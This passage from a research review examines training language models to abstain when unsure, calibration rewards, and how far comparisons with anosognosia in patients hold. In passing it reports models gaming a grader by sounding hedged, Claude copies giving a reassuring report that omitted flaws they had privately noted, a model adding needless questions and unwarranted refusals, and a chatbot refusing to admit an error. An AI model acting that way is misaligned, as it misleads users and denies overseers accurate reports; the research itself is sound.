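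Mohamadi and colleagues compared training with instructing more directly. They gave a small Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights a set of medical multiple-choice questions that included "I don't know" as an option. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model abstained on 6.6% of the questions. With a stated penalty of 5 points, it abstained on 5.9%. The researchers then trained a separate copy with each penalty. The copy trained with the 1-point penalty abstained on 46% of the questions and got 59% of the rest right. The copy trained with the 5-point penalty abstained on 93% and got 87% of the rest right. A copy trained without a penalty got 50% of its answers right.

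A model that gets about half of its answers right should decline most questions when its break-even confidence is 83%, so the prompted model clearly failed. But the test put prompting at a disadvantage. Just before it, the model had been trained for 30 steps on these questions to learn the answer format, and because that training gave no credit for abstaining, it in effect taught the model to guess. The researchers also tried only one wording, and in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, paraphrasing an ineffective rule made it effective.

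### Do larger models ignore stated penalties?

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested 11 larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with prompts that set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained at any penalty, though the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. At the 100-point penalty, even the best model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. The models also almost never abstained on school-level math problems.

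One math problem called for the total salary of a man and his colleague but gave only the man's raise, not his colleague's. DeepSeek-V3 identified the ambiguity, mentioned the 5-point penalty and wrote that the safest answer was "I don't know". It then wrote "But if forced to choose", although nothing in the prompt forced it to, and gave a wrong answer.

The paper's abstract concludes that prompts "cannot override" training that rewards answering. This is too strong, because the instruction had some effect when the questions were hard enough. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and one DeepSeek model's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still much too low, because a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues,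 GPT-4o followed a stated threshold much more closely when it first had to rate its confidence, so the format of the instruction may be part of the problem. Newer models may do better.

### What does the training change?

Several results suggest that training a model to abstain mostly makes it more likely to act on the limits it detects, rather than better at detecting them.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of the small Qwen model on logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. On one hard puzzle, the copy trained without a penalty wrote "I think I'm stuck here" and then gave a wrong answer. It answered wrongly in 48.4% of its attempts. A copy trained with a penalty of 1 wrote similar things but ended with "I don't know". It declined in 70.3% of its attempts and was wrong in only 7.8%. The first copy's transcript contradicts the researchers'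 claim that it never used language like "I'm stuck", which they offer as evidence that the penalty produced a new kind of self-monitoring. The first copy had apparently detected the trouble, but this didn't affect its answer.

*REIN* (2026) more directly separates models' ability to judge their own reliability from their ability to act on that judgment. One version of its training taught models to reflect on their answers, which made these judgments more accurate, but the models still answered every question. They began to abstain only after the researchers trained them specifically to do so.

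In 2025 Schmied and colleagues reported a similar gap between knowing and doing in simple decision-making games, where models often worked out the best move but didn't make it. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap. Those games didn't involve abstaining, but the result fits the idea that training can make a model more likely to act on its judgments.

Other researchers train the judgment and leave the decision to a program. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model gives both an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. It earns 1 point if the answer is right, minus the square of the difference between c and the outcome, which counts as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the expected deduction is

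p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on c, so the model does best by reporting c = p, its honest estimate. Ordinary reinforcement learning worsened the models' calibration, while this reward improved it, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data.

One such model can serve users with different needs, because a program can apply any threshold to its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own on 2,538 competition math problems, training both from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. When the penalty for a mistake was 1 point, the two methods did about equally well. When it was 10 points, both kept wrong answers below 3%, but the confidence method answered only 43% of the problems correctly, compared with 63% for a model trained with that penalty.

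Part of the reason may be that the model's confidence estimates were too coarse for the exact threshold to matter much. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, so the model must rarely have reported a confidence between those values.

### How many good answers does training cost?

A severe penalty for wrong answers can make a model decline nearly every question. A penalty of 20 led to complete abstention on the logic puzzles, and a penalty of 10 led to nearly complete abstention on the medical questions. This may be reasonable, because at a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 91% confidence, and even the most selective medical model got only 87% of its answers right.

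Mohamadi and colleagues report how a model trained without a penalty did on the questions that each cautious model usually declined. If the cautious model would have done about as well on those questions, their figures give the following rates.

| Questions | Penalty in training | Abstention recall | False abstention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 1 | 35% | 2% | 0.32 |
| Competition math | 10 | 74% | 29% | 0.45 |
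| Medical, same kind as in training | 1 | 60% | 36% | 0.24 |
| Medical, same kind as in training | 5 | 99% | 90% | 0.09 |
| Medical, new kind | 1 | 31% | 16% | 0.15 |

Training worked much better on math than on medicine. A model can check its reasoning on a math problem for contradictions, but it may have no similar way to check a half-remembered fact about a drug. The math model was also larger and far more accurate, so the subject may not be the only reason for the difference.

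False abstentions can also spread to other kinds of tasks. Reflection AI trained its model to ask users for missing information during tasks that required tools, then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers had to add penalties for needless questions and unwarranted refusals.

### Does it carry over to new subjects?

The last row of the table shows one test of transfer. The medical models were trained on short recall questions (median about 10 words), then tested on patient-based exam questions about ten times as long. The model with a penalty of 1 still declined questions it should have declined more often than ones it should have answered, but it was less selective than on the short questions.

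R-Tuning transferred badly in one case. After training on CRAG's factual questions, a model declined 91.3% of a set of school math problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% with only a prompt. It seems to have learned to say "I don't know" without learning which questions it should decline. With reinforcement learning on the same factual questions instead, the model got 84.6% of the math problems right and declined only 2.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%.

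The difference probably arises because reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts. When the model declines a question it usually answers correctly, the abstention scores below average and becomes less likely. R-Tuning only has the model copy a label, so nothing corrects it for abstaining too often. Reinforcement learning has had few tests on tasks far from its training, so it may not work as well there. Other trained self-knowledge has been narrow, including models' reports of their own compression and predictions of their own behavior.

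### Learning the words without the judgment

A model can also learn to sound uncertain because the grader rewards it. Reflection AI first tried a reward with five levels, from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, with hedged answers and abstentions in between. The grader had to infer the model's confidence from its wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection AI then switched to three levels and told the grader to count hedged answers as abstentions and to penalize responses that offered several answers at once.

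The reasons models give for abstaining may not mean much either. Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 abstentions on logic puzzles. In 59% of them, the model cited the time or effort involved, as in "This is taking too long". In 23% it cited the puzzle's difficulty. Its reasoning had reached an actual impasse in only 14%. Citing time had some basis, because responses had a length limit that the untrained model exceeded on about 90% of the hard puzzles. But the reasons were similar whether the abstention avoided a mistake or gave up a puzzle that a less cautious model usually solved. In one case, a copy trained with a penalty of 10 followed the same reasoning as a successful copy, then gave up one step before the solution.

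The abstentions were still informative. On the 154 math problems that the model with a penalty of 1 usually declined, the model without a penalty was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. It makes sense to trust such a model's decision to abstain more than its explanation.

### Do trained models follow instructions better?

*ConfQA* (2025) gives some reason to think that training and instructions are complements, meaning that a trained model responds to an instruction more strongly or more accurately than an untrained one. The paper fine-tuned a model to give its answer when it was right and to say "I am unsure" when it was wrong, and added the instruction "answer only if you are confident". Made-up answers fell from 20–40% to under 5% on several sets of questions, but remained at 15–25% without the instruction. Training had apparently turned a sentence that would be a vague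 caution to most models into a signal for a behavior this model had practiced.

It is harder to train a model to adjust its caution to the instruction it is given. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this on the math problems by stating a penalty in each prompt, chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The trained model abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across separate models trained at each penalty.

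The reward helps explain this. If a model ignores the stated penalty, its average reward is the same as if every mistake carried a penalty of 3.6, the mean of the five penalties. It can therefore improve a lot by becoming moderately cautious about everything, and must still learn that adjusting to the stated penalty increases its reward further. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

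*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an even clearer failure. The researchers trained a model with the prompt Kalai and colleagues proposed, giving each question a random threshold between 0 and 1 and a matching penalty. The model became more cautious and made fewer mistakes as training went on, but its refusal rate barely depended on the threshold in the prompt.

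*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses the same problem and reports success in training models to adjust their decisions to a confidence target in the prompt, without a separate program to turn confidence into a decision. If the method works as reported, a developer could train a model once and let each user state how serious a mistake would be. Many people who write cautions into prompts already assume they can do this.

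## How well does the comparison between patients and models hold?

Some people who compare language models with neurological patients only want a better word for the models' mistakes. Others use the comparison to design experiments, and a few hope that methods for reducing errors in one will also reduce them in the other.

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a model that invents a fact hasn't perceived anything. A patient who confabulates, by contrast, fills a gap with a falsehood without recognizing it as one. Confabulation often accompanies unawareness of deficits, particularly after damage to the right side of the brain, which can leave patients with an unrealistically optimistic view of themselves. Smith and colleagues liken a model to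 the left hemisphere working alone, and a person who checks its output to the missing right hemisphere.

"Confabulation" has since acquired a narrower meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may give a different answer if asked again. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right protein mutation and sometimes a similar but wrong one. By this definition, a patient who told the same false story every day would not be confabulating.

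de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, say that the likeness lies mainly in observable behavior and that the mechanisms are fundamentally different. But they also compare treatments. Patients who hear voices can learn to ask themselves "Does this make sense?" and "Do others perceive this too?" The equivalents for a model are rechecking its own reasoning and having other models review its answer. Engineers already used both methods, so here the comparison describes remedies without producing new ones.

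The comparison has also been used to suggest that better sleep and less stress may help patients catch their errors, because extra computation often reduces errors in models. Sleep may well help, but only research on people could show that it does.

### Aware but unconcerned

Izawa and colleagues started from anosognosia in their experiments on compressed models. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) proposes a different condition, anosodiaphoria, in which a patient acknowledges a deficit but doesn't seem to mind. *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer’s disease* describes such patients as seeming aware of their deficits when they speak, but emotionally unconcerned and prone to act inappropriately. The two conditions may lie on a continuum.

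Fukui had models review long documents containing contradictions between distant sections. In one contract, one clause sent all disputes to arbitration while another sent some to a Tokyo court. Nine of the ten models found 62–79% of the contradictions when a single copy read the whole document. When five copies reviewed different sections and combined their findings, each model's detection rate fell by about two-thirds or more. This is unsurprising because no copy was responsible for the whole document.

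In one run, copies of Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in private notes that the contract's asymmetries all favored the same party. Their joint report praised the work and mentioned none of the four contradictions. Fukui argues that "anosognosia" is the wrong word for this, because a patient with anosognosia doesn't recognize the deficit. The notes show that the model recognized the fault but later failed to treat it as something to report.

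The distinction is useful, but this run is weak evidence for it. The notes describe the contract as one-sided, though a reader could notice that and still miss that two clauses name different places to settle a dispute. Fukui also couldn't measure how common the behavior was, because the automated judge was right only 17–50% of the time when it flagged a report as falsely reassuring, depending on the wording of its instructions. The cases also differ, because the flaw was in a contract, whereas a patient with anosodiaphoria is unconcerned about his own impairment. Fukui calls the term "a behavioral analogue, not a diagnosis".

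Anosodiaphoria is still a closer match than anosognosia for a model that repeats a limit from its prompt and then ignores it. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested are probably a better example than the contract reviewers, because some of them identified an obstacle and carried on. But a doctor can often judge a patient's lack of concern from mood and tone as well as behavior, whereas calling a model "unconcerned" adds nothing to saying that it mentions the limit and doesn't act on it.

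### Likenesses

Five likenesses could support the comparison.

| Likeness | Example in patients | Example in models |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a limit without acting on it | A man agrees that he shouldn't drive but keeps asking for the car keys | An agent identifies an obstacle and carries on |
| Answering a correction with a new excuse | A patient defends her view with a more elaborate story | A chatbot refuses to admit a mistake |
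| Learning more from practice with feedback than from description | Video of their own cooking reduces patients' errors more than verbal feedback alone | Reinforcement learning makes abstention more selective than a prompt does |
| Narrow gains | Patients improve on a similar recipe but not at planning a route | Models trained to report one kind of compression fail on another |
| Benefit from outside support | Checklists, alarms and supervision | Programs that decide which tasks a model attempts |

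Patients and models are most alike in that both can state a limit without acting on it, but patients can also do the reverse. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, some patients deny that they are paralyzed yet avoid tasks that require the paralyzed limb. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues in which patients who were unaware of their paralysis responded more slowly than healthy people when a distracting word was related to paralysis, but not when it was neutral.

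These patients' unstated knowledge therefore affects what they do. Izawa and colleagues found information about compression in models' internal activity, but they didn't show that this information made the models behave more cautiously. A closer equivalent to the patients would be a model that claims it can multiply long numbers unaided but uses a calculator every time.

The comparison is weakest for the new excuses that patients make when corrected. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, ChatGPT mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes and refused to acknowledge the error when questioned, but this is only an anecdote. Other models have given false reasons for declining to answer, though not in response to a correction.

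The remaining similarities are real but not specific to brain damage, so they aren't evidence of anosognosia. A learner driver, for example, also gets more from practice with an instructor than from reading a manual. Skill with a small car only partly carries over to a truck, and a second brake pedal for the instructor prevents accidents.

The causes may differ too. *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* found the most lasting gains from treatments in which patients compared the movement they intended with what happened. But reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior even when the model could not have detected its own mistake.

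Patients' narrow gains have a plausible explanation that may not apply to models. Izawa and colleagues cite evidence that unawareness of problems with movement, vision and touch can each occur without the others, which suggests that the brain monitors each one separately. Their models seem to have learned only to recognize particular compression methods.

### Differences

Many patients reject what they are told about their deficits, while models usually accept it, at least in words. A patient who finally admits that his memory is poor has revised a belief about himself. A model's agreement is little evidence of progress, because the model may accept a false description just as readily.

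Patients may also forget what a therapist told them, whereas a system prompt is present in every conversation. Forgetting between sessions therefore can't explain a model's failures, although the prompt might still lose influence during a long task. However, a patient can carry a lesson from one day to the next. De Boer and colleagues point out that models don't retain a personal memory across conversations unless someone provides it, and that newer models that can store information about users don't build it into a continuously updated picture of themselves.

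Another difference is that patients lost an ability they once had. StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a medical reference article, attributes the condition to an inability to update one's self-image, so a patient's self-image may be wrong now but was once roughly right. An overconfident model has no earlier, more accurate self-image. Izawa and colleagues say that human anosognosia comes from damage to working monitoring circuits, but that models "likely never developed them". Their experiment is closer to brain damage than most because a compressed model has an earlier, uncompressed version. But the uncompressed models couldn't reliably report their precision either, so compression hadn't taken that ability away.

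*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes too far in saying that models have no internal monitors for uncertainty or likely error, given the evidence from Kumaran and colleagues that models' internal confidence affects which questions they decline. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers often blame deficits in self-monitoring for mismatches between a model's internal uncertainty and the confidence it expresses. That explanation assumes that models have some internal uncertainty to express. It is safer to say that models have some monitoring but never had a healthy human version of it to recover.

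Fear and grief also shape how patients respond. *The neurological implications of metacognition* describes a theory that emotional factors may add to a failure of the brain's comparison process by making awareness "psychologically intolerable". *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial* discusses using positive or negative comments on a patient's actions to influence anosognosia, and the anxiety and depression that can accompany changes in awareness. Rewards for guessing are enough to explain why a model bluffs, so the clinical advice to address a patient's distress before discussing his limits has no obvious counterpart in prompt writing.

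Showing patients their own behavior sometimes restores their awareness, but showing models their own writing did not. The test on models was harder, because the compressed models saw only their own text and had nothing to compare it with. A patient who sees their arm lying still in a video already knows what a moving arm looks like. Izawa and colleagues also trained models to identify which version of a model had produced a text. The models learned to pick out 4-bit text more than 85% of the time when they could compare it with text from other versions, but they barely beat guessing when they saw one text alone. Showing a model its failed answers beside correct ones might therefore work better, and would be more like showing a patient the video.

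### Testing the comparison

Research on aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage, shows how to test a comparison between patients and models. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged a model called LLaVA by adding random noise to its weights. They then had it name the same 175 pictures as 88 stroke patients and checked whether the same pictures caused the same kinds of mistake in both.

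LLaVA chooses words partly by meaning but doesn't assemble them from sounds. The researchers therefore predicted that it would resemble patients in errors such as "dog" for "cat", but not in errors such as "mat" for "cat". The results matched this prediction. Across the pictures, the correlation between model and patients was 0.32 to 0.50 for six of the eight kinds of response. For the other two, similar-sounding words and invented words unrelated to the target, it was about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

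This is better evidence than a general resemblance because the researchers predicted in advance where patients and models would differ. But it is weaker than "six of eight" sounds. They made definite predictions for only six kinds of response, including correct answers, and left the other two open. One of the mismatches was also partly known, since *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) had reported that damaged models made too few errors of the "mat" kind. Unfamiliar objects may also be hard for both patients and models to name, even if the two find words in different ways.

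A likeness between models and patients can also disappear when they are compared in more detail. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some of the weights in five small models to zero. They then used the same checklist of symptoms to score the models' writing and 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. Some damaged models were closer to one type of aphasia than to others, as earlier studies had reported. But the models and the patients differed greatly in which symptoms they had and how many, which a study that only matched each model to the nearest diagnosis would have missed.

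Researchers can also make a model resemble a patient by searching for damage that has that effect. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a program disabled parts of a model until a classifier rated the model's output as more likely than not to show a chosen type of aphasia. The program succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, and human experts usually agreed with the classifier. The right damage can therefore make a model sound like a patient, but this result doesn't show that damage usually does. The paper uses the types of aphasia only to classify failures and doesn't assume that models have parts corresponding to brain regions.

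Research on unawareness has no comparable test yet. A test could score what patients and models say about a limit separately from what they do, and predict where patients and models should differ. For example, if some patients fail because they forget, a written reminder that stays in view should help them more than repeating the prompt helps a model.

The analogy can suggest experiments to run on models, but clinical results aren't evidence about models. Predicting the models' behavior from the patients' would have been badly wrong here, because verbal feedback alone seems to have done little for patients, while a written policy made robot-planning models abstain far more often on flawed instructions.

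### Does clinical language mislead?

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that words borrowed from psychology encourage unfounded assumptions about what a system can do. They review several proposed replacements for "hallucination", each of which brings its own assumptions. "Mirage" places the illusion in the user instead of the machine, and "bullshit" implies that the model has no concern for truth. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023), in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”*, argue that "hallucination" can also stigmatize patients who hallucinate, and propose "AI misinformation" instead.

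News coverage of a study that gave chatbots tests for dementia shows how a clinical word can mislead. ScienceAlert's *Scientists Tested AI for Cognitive Decline. The Results Were a Shock* reported an impairment "similar to decline in humans" that was more severe in earlier models. But those models were already less capable when their developers released them, and their weights haven't deteriorated since. "Anosognosia" could mislead in a similar way, because it suggests that the model was once aware of its abilities and lost that awareness through damage.

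Zakharova raises a more philosophical objection in *Missing the Subject*. On what she calls the "lightweight account", a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behavior. She argues that this account leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection. If she is right, a model could judge its chances perfectly and abstain at the right times without introspecting.

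Freire and colleagues accept psychological terms as shorthand if writers state how far the term applies and separate a comparison of function from a claim about underlying abilities. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can learn from patterns of failure without a complete theory of brains or models. This is a good defense of comparing behavior. But the paper also says that if damage to part of a model produces the same errors as damage to a brain region, this is evidence that the two perform related computations. That claim needs more support, because different faults can produce the same symptom, just as a flat battery or an empty tank can stop a car from starting.

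Comparing behavior doesn't depend on that stronger claim, or on whether Zakharova is right about introspection. If a question about a dog's medicine leaves out the dog's weight, researchers can check whether a model mentions the missing weight and whether it gives a dose anyway. They can check the same two things when a patient is given a recipe with a missing ingredient, even if the patient and the model go wrong for unrelated reasons.
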